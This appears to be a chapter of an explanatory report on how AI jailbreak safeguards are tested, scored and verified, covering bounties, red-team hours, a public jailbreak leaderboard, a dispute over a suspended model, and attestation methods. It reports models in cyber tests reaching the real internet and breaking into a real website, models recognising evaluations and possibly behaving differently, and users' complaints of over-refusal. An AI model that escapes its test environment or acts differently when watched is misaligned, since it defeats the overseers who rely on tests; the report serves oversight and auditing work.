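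The public result also makes the earlier lack of a winner less impressive. One universal jailbreak among 339 entrants is a success rate of about 0.3 percent. If each of the 183 people in the closed contest had independently had that chance of success, there would have been a 58 percent chance that none of them succeeded. This comparison is rough because the two contests had different questions and time limits. But a contest that size could easily produce no winner even if its filters were no stronger than those beaten in the public one.

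### OpenAI's bounties of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology, and has moved towards a smaller audience and larger prizes. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to attack ChatGPT agent in a ten-level challenge. Later that summer, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that needed several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the questions to five, and covered the model only in the Codex Desktop app.

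In July 2026 OpenAI made this a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) lists these terms but not the number of entrants, hours or successes in any earlier round.

These bounties meet some of Schneier's objections. Selecting applicants by experience should keep out people who just want to try their luck, and OpenAI may pay for partial wins, though only at its own discretion. An open-ended programme also gives attackers more than a week. But the prizes are still modest. At Schneier's rate, an expert who saw a one-in-ten chance of winning the $25,000 could justify 20 hours of work, or 40 hours if the prize were $50,000.

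The secrecy of OpenAI's private bounty may be sensible, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous, and OpenAI can fix whatever the participants find. But while the bounty can make the safeguard stronger, it gives outsiders no evidence of that. A parent or regulator who hears nothing about a winner can't tell whether a hundred experts failed, only three applied, or someone succeeded and isn't allowed to talk about it.

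### When an unclaimed prize is informative

An unclaimed prize counts as evidence only if the reward compensates a skilled attacker for the work and the risk of finding nothing. The reward should also compete with what the attack would be worth to a criminal. Paying for partial results, as Schneier did, makes the work less risky and reveals weaknesses short of a full break.

The challenge has to last long enough for people to learn from their failures. Anthropic's entrants didn't succeed until the sixth day, and Hobbs didn't until the sixteenth. The company should fix the closing date before the challenge starts, so that it can't end early while the safeguard is still unbroken. It should also leave the safeguard unchanged throughout, so that the result applies to a known version.

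The number of entrants matters only if they are capable and work differently from one another. Suppose 300 skilled people try independently and all fail. By the rule of three, the chance that another such person would succeed is at most about 1 percent. If a thousand equally skilled people then attacked the real product, about ten of them could still succeed.

A company could check contest entrants' skill by having them attack both its current filter and an older one with a known weakness, without telling them which is which. If many entrants break the old filter and none breaks the new one, that is good evidence that the new filter is stronger. If nobody breaks either, the entrants probably weren't skilled enough. A company that doesn't want to depend on who enters can commission experts instead.

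Finally, the company has to publish how many people entered, how long they worked, how far they got and which claims of success it rejected. It could publish every entry in full for a lock or a cipher, but entries against an AI filter may contain attacks that still work, so an independent judge should keep them and confirm the published count. The same judge should decide who has won, because the company saves money and embarrassment each time it rejects a claim.

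## Letting outside experts attack the safeguard and report its strength

Instead of running a contest, a company can hire experts to attack its safeguard, pay them whether or not they succeed, and have them record what they tried. It should expect them to succeed eventually. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. Newer models are harder to break, but in a November 2026 contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attackers still broke the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3 percent of attempts.

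Almost any AI safeguard can be broken, so customers learn more from how much work that takes than from whether it can be done. Safes have long been rated this way. The American rating TL-30 means that a safe withstood experts with common tools for 30 minutes of working time. The resistance a safeguard needs depends on the attacker. A filter that takes an expert 40 hours to break will stop a casual attacker, but perhaps not a group that has planned an attack for a year.

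### Hours, money and shares of requests

Testers often report how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, whose team at the institute does this testing, calls this a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The result depends on how good the experts are, what they already know about similar filters, and luck.

Suppose an expert has the same chance of breaking the safeguard in every hour, and needs μ hours on average. The chance of failing for H hours through bad luck is then e^(−H/μ). This chance is 5 percent when μ ≈ H/3, which is the rule of three applied to time. If experts work for 300 hours without success, the average time needed to break the safeguard is probably at least 100 hours.

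If some of the experts succeed, the best estimate of μ is the total number of hours worked divided by the number of breaks. Suppose the invented company with the chat app hires three experts for up to 40 hours each. One breaks the filter after 22 hours, another after 35, and the third runs out of time. That makes 97 hours for two breaks, or about 49 hours per break. With only two breaks, the true average could be anywhere from about 13 to 400 hours. The company should publish all three results, not just the third expert's 40 hours. The model is also too simple, because experts learn as they go, so their chances probably improve.

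An estimate of what an attack costs can include wages, computing and new accounts, so it is easier to compare with an attacker's budget than a count of hours is. But it goes out of date as AI gets cheaper and attackers share their tools. Estimates in hours or money usually cover only the first break, since other people can reuse a published jailbreak without spending either.

A third measure is the share of harmful requests or attempts that succeed. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon, so Astra's extra protection might amount to 13 more messages. That protection would matter more if the company suspended accounts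 after a few suspicious requests.

Success rates also depend on what counts as an answer. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model may comply with a request and still give information that is wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to check the answers, or at least a sample of an automatic grader's verdicts.

These measures mean little without the rate of false alarms. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of the index's five tests checks whether the refusals hold up against common attacks.

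### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute's best-known result compares two systems released six months apart. Using an attack that was already public, an expert needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. The second system required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

Some of that difference may be luck. If each figure comes from a single break and the two systems were equally strong, the simple model above would produce a gap at least this wide about 5 percent of the time. But the public attack wasn't enough to break the second system, which also suggests it really was stronger. Davies credits the companies' investment in extra filters and training rather than the models' greater intelligence. In data from a public competition, a standard measure of ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in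 how well models resisted attacks.

A company shouldn't use its strongest test result to describe the whole product. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Safeguards are weaker still on models whose weights anyone can download, since users can train away the refusals and switch off any filters.

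The institute doesn't name the models in these comparisons. That may make companies more willing to cooperate, but a business choosing between two products can't find out which one held up against attack for 7 hours.

In 2026 the institute also helped test Claude Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total were 3,000 hours, the average time to a break would be at least about 1,000 hours under the simple model. But Anthropic gave only one total for all the testers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work was independent or how skilled it was.

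### The same attacks on four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that does name the products. The researchers tested four models on requests about five dangers: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and experts put together another 500. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests about at least one danger.

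| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The ranking is convincing because every model faced the same attacks, and Timm and colleagues found that other ways of calculating the cost changed the amounts but not the order. The size of the gap is less certain. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random tries means up to 0.3 percent of combinations might still work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about a twentieth of Grok's 6.3 percent, but the costs differ by a factor of more than 200. The rest of the gap must come from other parts of the calculation, which also accounts for the cost of each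 try and how many jailbreaks are near-duplicates.

The $58 attack may work for only one of the five dangers, because the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal for a single danger. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, instead describes the $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information in every domain tested. The experts found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 among their 500 combinations, although they had found ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, the newer model did about as badly as the old one or worse. A reader who cares about one danger therefore needs the figure for that danger.

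FAR.AI cautions that its costs assume an attacker who already has the toolkit, so they leave out the work of building one. They also measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what a criminal would pay for it. The researchers held some attacks back and left out all attacks that change in response to the model's answers. Skilled people do adapt in this way, as GAO's investigators did. FAR.AI therefore says that its test can show a model is weak but can't certify one as secure.

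The random search is still useful as a cheap first test. For Grok and Gemini, it succeeded most in the areas where the experts also succeeded most, with a correlation of 0.93. A regulator with a small budget could run it on every model, then have experts attack the ones that pass.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and a government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Fable 5 was. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Soon afterwards, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

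Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

After the government learned of the researchers' report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes its contents. Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

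The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full cyberattack abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It later named Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 among the models that found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

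This is the right kind of comparison, because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same result from a model that anyone can use. If Anthropic's results are correct, they are strong evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was harmless. They don't show what else the technique could have produced if pushed further, and the government's account differs on that point. To settle it, independent experts would have had to spend a fixed number of hours using the technique to try to get something only Mythos could do, then publish whether they succeeded.

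A senior official also told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and unwilling to address the concerns. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the government had first asked it, without giving details, to take the model down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks going through the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new filter to block the behaviour in the report. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

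### What persuaded the government

Anthropic said the new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It didn't say how many cases it had tried, and supporting that figure would take about 300 cases without a miss. Even if the figure is right, an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic answers that the few replies that get through may contain some information, but too little to help an attacker.

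The bigger limitation is that the 99 percent figure applies to one technique, which the company knew about when it trained the filter. Attackers can switch to others. To find out whether Fable 5 had become harder to break, new experts would have had to attack the old and new filters for equal amounts of time, without knowing which was which. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints from users that the model now refused basic questions about biology.

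Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But if the old safeguards were already that strong, the centre's verdict can't explain why the government first banned the model and then allowed it back.

The government's own account is mostly about Anthropic's promises. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter seen by Reuters in which Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments. Publicly, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would end up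 in the wrong hands. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had led to the decision.

Outsiders can't be sure, but the promises probably mattered at least as much as the filter, since officials had complained about trust from the start and the conditions in the letter concern how Anthropic will behave. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and were not required to. Another company in the same position would therefore not know what test result, if any, would get its model back.

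### A common scale for jailbreaks

Software companies rate newly found vulnerabilities on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI companies had nothing similar in June 2026, so "jailbreak" could mean anything from a trivial slip to complete failure. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

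- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Experts can raise the final level but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0, however easy it is to use.

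The first point is measured against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon jailbreak would also have scored 0 by Anthropic's account, but near the top by the officials' account. Nobody could have used the scale to determine which account was true. Scoring both accounts would have shown that they differed mainly on the first two points, which a tester can check.

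By November the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the forum proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of use. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its six member companies. The list doesn't include the maker of Grok, the model that did worst in FAR.AI's tests.

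A shared scale also doesn't settle who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A company has a reason to give jailbreaks of its own models low scores, and the finder may prefer high ones, so a third party should decide when they disagree.

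### What the testers get to use

An expert who can use only the public app is in much the same position as a real attacker, and can measure how well the whole system resists attack. With more access, the expert can also find out why attacks succeed or fail.

| What the company provides | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The public app | The effort needed to get past all the layers together |
| Accounts that stay open, with a note of when the company would have closed them | Separate figures for the filters and for account bans |
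| The model without its filters, and the filters without the model | How much each layer contributes |
| Filter scores, logs and interviews with staff | Faster discovery of weak points, and a check on the company's own figures |
| The model's weights | What a thief who stole the model could do with it |

Suppose experts need 20 hours to break the invented company's app, but only 15 minutes with the filter turned off. Nearly all the protection comes from the filter. If it crashes, the model's own refusals will hardly slow an attacker down, so the company should test the filter every day. If the experts needed 15 hours without the filter, a crash would be much less urgent. Testing only the complete app would not distinguish these cases, because the result would be 20 hours in both.

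Testing a model without safeguards also shows whether it has dangerous abilities that need blocking. If the model can't help anyone make a weapon even without a filter, a weak filter does little harm. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either set alone can hide an important risk.

Reports have to state how much access the testers had, since an expert who can read the filter's scores will usually break it sooner than one who can't. A safeguard that lasts ten hours against testers who can read the scores may be stronger than one that lasts 15 hours against testers who can't. If reports left out the level of access, a company could make its safeguard look stronger by giving testers less access.

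After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to give designated government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its own technical staff help them. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them independently.

### Two tests that reached the real internet

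Removing safeguards for a test can be dangerous. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents that occurred while outside testers were measuring its models' hacking skills under conditions unavailable to the public.

In the first, the UK AI Security Institute had turned off the cybersecurity filters and given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but nobody had told them exactly how they could use the internet. The institute found 19 cases in which a model went beyond the simulated network. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with real internet services, among other things, and the rest involved another company's model. The test began on 25 July. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour.

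The second incident was at Irregular, a security company. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The imaginary target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

The testers had lowered these models' safeguards, so neither incident shows how the public versions behave. But both show that testers need safeguards of their own, and that these can fail unnoticed too. The institute took three days to notice its problem. A tester could catch such a problem sooner by planting a canary just outside the permitted network, such as a fake server that no model has reason to contact, and stopping the test as soon as one does.

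### Who chooses and pays the testers

Most outside testers depend on the companies they test. FAR.AI publicly ranks companies' safeguards, but Gleave, who leads it, says it also tests unreleased models for many of them. A tester who publishes a harsh result may not get access to the next model. Government institutes don't depend on the companies for income, but they often depend on them for early access.

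Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them, but in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects their work. AI testers have no such supervisor. Until they do, a test report should state who chose and paid the testers, whether the fee depended on the result, and whether the company could change or block publication. Companies could also pay into a common fund and let a separate body assign the testers, so that testers wouldn't lose work for finding a jailbreak.

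*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the product is. Level 1 resembles today's better outside tests, in which the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time with limited access. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. Level 4 would involve continuous checks that still work if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and would be reliable enough for a treaty between countries that distrust each other. The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

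The levels would help readers interpret a claim like "independent experts found no serious problems". At level 1, this means that experts with a few weeks and limited access found nothing serious, and it still depends partly on the company having told them the truth. Many companies have not yet reached level 1. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

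### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them by attacking them and to document the results, but it lets a company's own staff do this. Companies that sign the code of practice the EU published in 2025 agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

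The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, though most companies will have noticed what happened to Fable 5 ten days after the order.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, borrows much of the Californian text. The Californian law punishes false statements about these matters but doesn't require an outside test, so a developer that hired no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that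 it hired none.

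## Proving that the safeguard tested is the one in use

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. About 590,000 cars had this software, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a history of the case by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In normal driving, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American law calls such software a defeat device.

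The software could recognise the test because the car always followed the same pattern of speeds on rollers, as Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It*. The main American pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish it so that any laboratory can repeat the test fairly, but this also let Volkswagen's software check the time and distance driven against the pattern. If they didn't match, the software relaxed some of the controls, which reduced wear on the soot filter. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. They also found a simpler, timer-based one in the Fiat 500X.

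Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by testing cars on ordinary roads. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that they drove three diesel cars around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. California's regulator ran laboratory tests for the same project, so the researchers could compare them with the road results. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

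EPA then changed its own tests. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned manufacturers to expect extra tests under any conditions a car might meet in normal use, and reminded them that they had to supply production cars on request. Testing production cars in the laboratory would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the cars it sold passed there too. An outsider therefore has to check both that the tested product is the one in use and that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

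### How an AI product can differ from its test

An AI company can recognise a government institute by its accounts or internet addresses. Suppose the filter in the invented company's chat app scores each message from 0 to 1 for danger. The company could block messages above 0.3 for the institute but only those above 0.8 for everyone else. The institute would then report a much lower miss rate than users experience. This could also happen by accident, if an engineer gave testers early access to a better filter and forgot that other users still had the old one.

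A company may also never release the version it submits for testing. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes, and released a different version. A company could do the same in a safety test.

Companies also change products after a test. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a note to the system card saying it had changed the disputed restrictions on frontier AI development. Anyone who tested the restrictions on the first day had tested a version that was no longer in use.

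Other changes are accidents. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that bugs in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Grok also ran on the social network X with altered instructions three times that year, and its owner blamed rogue employees or a bad update.

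A safeguard may also be switched on for some accounts and not others, as in the dispute over alerts from newly linked teenage accounts.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, whereas somebody had to write Volkswagen's defeat device. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Someone who read only the models' written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

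Asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test at the time, because the question itself may prompt the idea. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print the sign § in its answer whenever it judged a request to be a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign before it appeared, using three families of methods that read a model's internal activity, and none was consistently better than chance.

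The trained model spotted exams much more reliably than harmful requests. It printed the sign in 99.7 percent of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5 percent of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the researchers told it that the HarmBench requests were a test, the figure rose to 94.3 percent. This is mildly reassuring for people who test refusals, but the result comes from one specially trained model that is weaker than the leading ones.

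Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, thoughts about being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In another, such thoughts made models less likely to act covertly. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added these thoughts to the reasoning of several open models, or removed them, and found little effect on the answers.

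The type of test a model suspects may explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it suspected a test of its limits. A test can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

*SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. This doesn't prove that the suspicion made it safer, because an obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right response, but still carried out the instruction.

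### Testing again after release

The easiest check uses the West Virginia researchers' method. A tester sends the same requests twice, once from accounts the company knows about and once from ordinary-looking accounts it doesn't. Suppose the app misses 2 of 300 dangerous requests from the known accounts and 15 of 300 from the others. If the company treated all accounts alike, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 400 tries. The company would have to explain the difference, which might come from a stricter filter for testers or from an innocent fault that affects new accounts.

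The tester should repeat the comparison at irregular intervals after release. The covert requests have to look like requests from real users, because otherwise a model that detects tests may behave equally well in both sets.

Covert tests are slow to detect a change of model if the new model refuses about as often as the old one. But the new model may have different weaknesses, and the results of earlier expert attacks no longer apply to it. Outsiders can use a statistical test to check directly whether the model has changed.

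### Checking whether the model has changed

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, after calculating the probability of every possible token. Some companies show programmers the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored models by sending the single letter "x" every hour and recording these logarithms for the first token of the reply.

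The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because the computers process each request alongside different ones. The researchers therefore compared averages from two periods. To judge whether a difference is due to chance, one can mix the measurements from both periods, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If they rarely do, the model or something around it has probably changed.

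In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour costs about $0.14 a year. The researchers watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

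In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues used only the text of the replies, because only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter revealed token probabilities. At its lowest randomness setting, a model almost always picks the most probable token. For some inputs, though, two tokens are practically tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which only one token appears.

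Suppose a tester finds five such inputs and sends each three times. If the ties are even and the model hasn't changed, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all three replies to a given input are the same. The chance of this happening for all five inputs is about 1 in 1,000, so that result would be good evidence of a change. With this design, the researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one of them, Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one, as its public changelog confirmed.

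A provider might instead replace only some of the answers, for example by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The tester runs a copy of that model and calculates for each answer

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ measures how improbable the answer's t-th token is under the copy, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of sₜ expected under the copy at that point. The method first adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, which shift all the answers together, and then counts the answers with z above 3.

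With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the method could usually detect a provider that replaced 10 percent of its answers. It did so at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings, but never in one of the other three. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9 percent of audits, so a tester should repeat the audit before accusing anyone. The method needs the model's weights, so it can't check services such as ChatGPT or Claude, whose owners keep the weights secret.

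These tests check the model and may miss a change to the filter. The letter "x" is harmless, so a filter would let it through whether its threshold was 0.3 or 0.8. The tests also can't show whether a change made the product more dangerous. Their main use is to show when an old safety result may no longer apply, which requires someone to record the model's replies at the time of the safety test.

A dishonest provider could build a defeat device against these checks too. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that it could recognise specially constructed requests and send only those to the genuine model. An account that sends "x" every hour is easy to spot. A test made of ordinary questions is harder to spot but more expensive.

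### Proof-of-Guardrail

A user could request proof from the computer of which program it is running, instead of inferring this from the answers. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't look into or alter. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program the enclave is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to prove that an AI agent's answer passed through a particular guardrail, the paper's word for a safeguard such as a filter.

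The developer wants to keep the agent secret, but the guardrail is public. The proof works like this:

1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a public program and loads it into an enclave. The hardware measures the program by computing its hash.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the enclave. The public program controls everything that goes into and out of the agent, and applies the guardrail.
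3. A user sends a message. The program runs the agent, checks the answer and computes a hash of the message and answer together.
4. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes, with a key that the developer can't get at.
5. The user checks the signature, computes the hash of the published program and compares it with the one in the document. The user then does the same for the message and answer.

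The program's hash no longer matches if the developer removes the guardrail, nor does the other hash if the developer changes the answer afterwards. Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by changing the guardrail in 10 trials, the answer in 100, and the signed document in another 100. The checks detected every attempt. This confirms that the system works as designed, though the attacks were simple ones that it should always catch.

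The enclave made the guardrail and agent about 34 percent slower on average. Signing took another 0.1 seconds, and the user's check took 0.005 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month) for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. A business could easily afford that for one agent. But these figures don't include running a large model in an enclave, because the agent got its answers from GPT-5.1 over the internet.

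The content filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, also ran on an outside service. The attestation therefore proved that the program had sent the text to that service and followed the reply, but not which model had produced the reply. If the service had switched to a weaker filter, the proof would still have been valid. Running the filter inside the enclave would fix this, but the enclave would need more memory and computing power.

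### A valid proof of a weak filter

Jin and colleagues stress that a proof that a guardrail ran isn't a proof of safety. On a set of real conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of the unsafe content (its recall), and 59 percent of what it flagged really was unsafe (its precision). The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56.

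The filter missed 46 percent of the unsafe content, and each miss could still have come with a valid proof. A user who mistook the signature for a guarantee of safety would be worse off than one who had no proof and stayed careful.

A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and train the agent to get past it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail altogether. Jin and colleagues suggest loading the agent only as text instructions, which can't run as a program. Users also have to trust the hardware maker or, in this experiment, Amazon, whose cloud service measured the program and protected the signing key.

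In the demonstration, users of a Telegram chatbot got the proof only if they asked for it. A developer could exploit that by running a copy without the safeguard for people who never ask. The user's app should therefore check every answer automatically and treat a missing proof as a failure.

### Tying a model to its test result

Proof-of-Guardrail does not test how well the guardrail works, so someone else must. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the test inside an enclave. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither can copy the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and signs a document that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. Anyone can look up the document in a public log.

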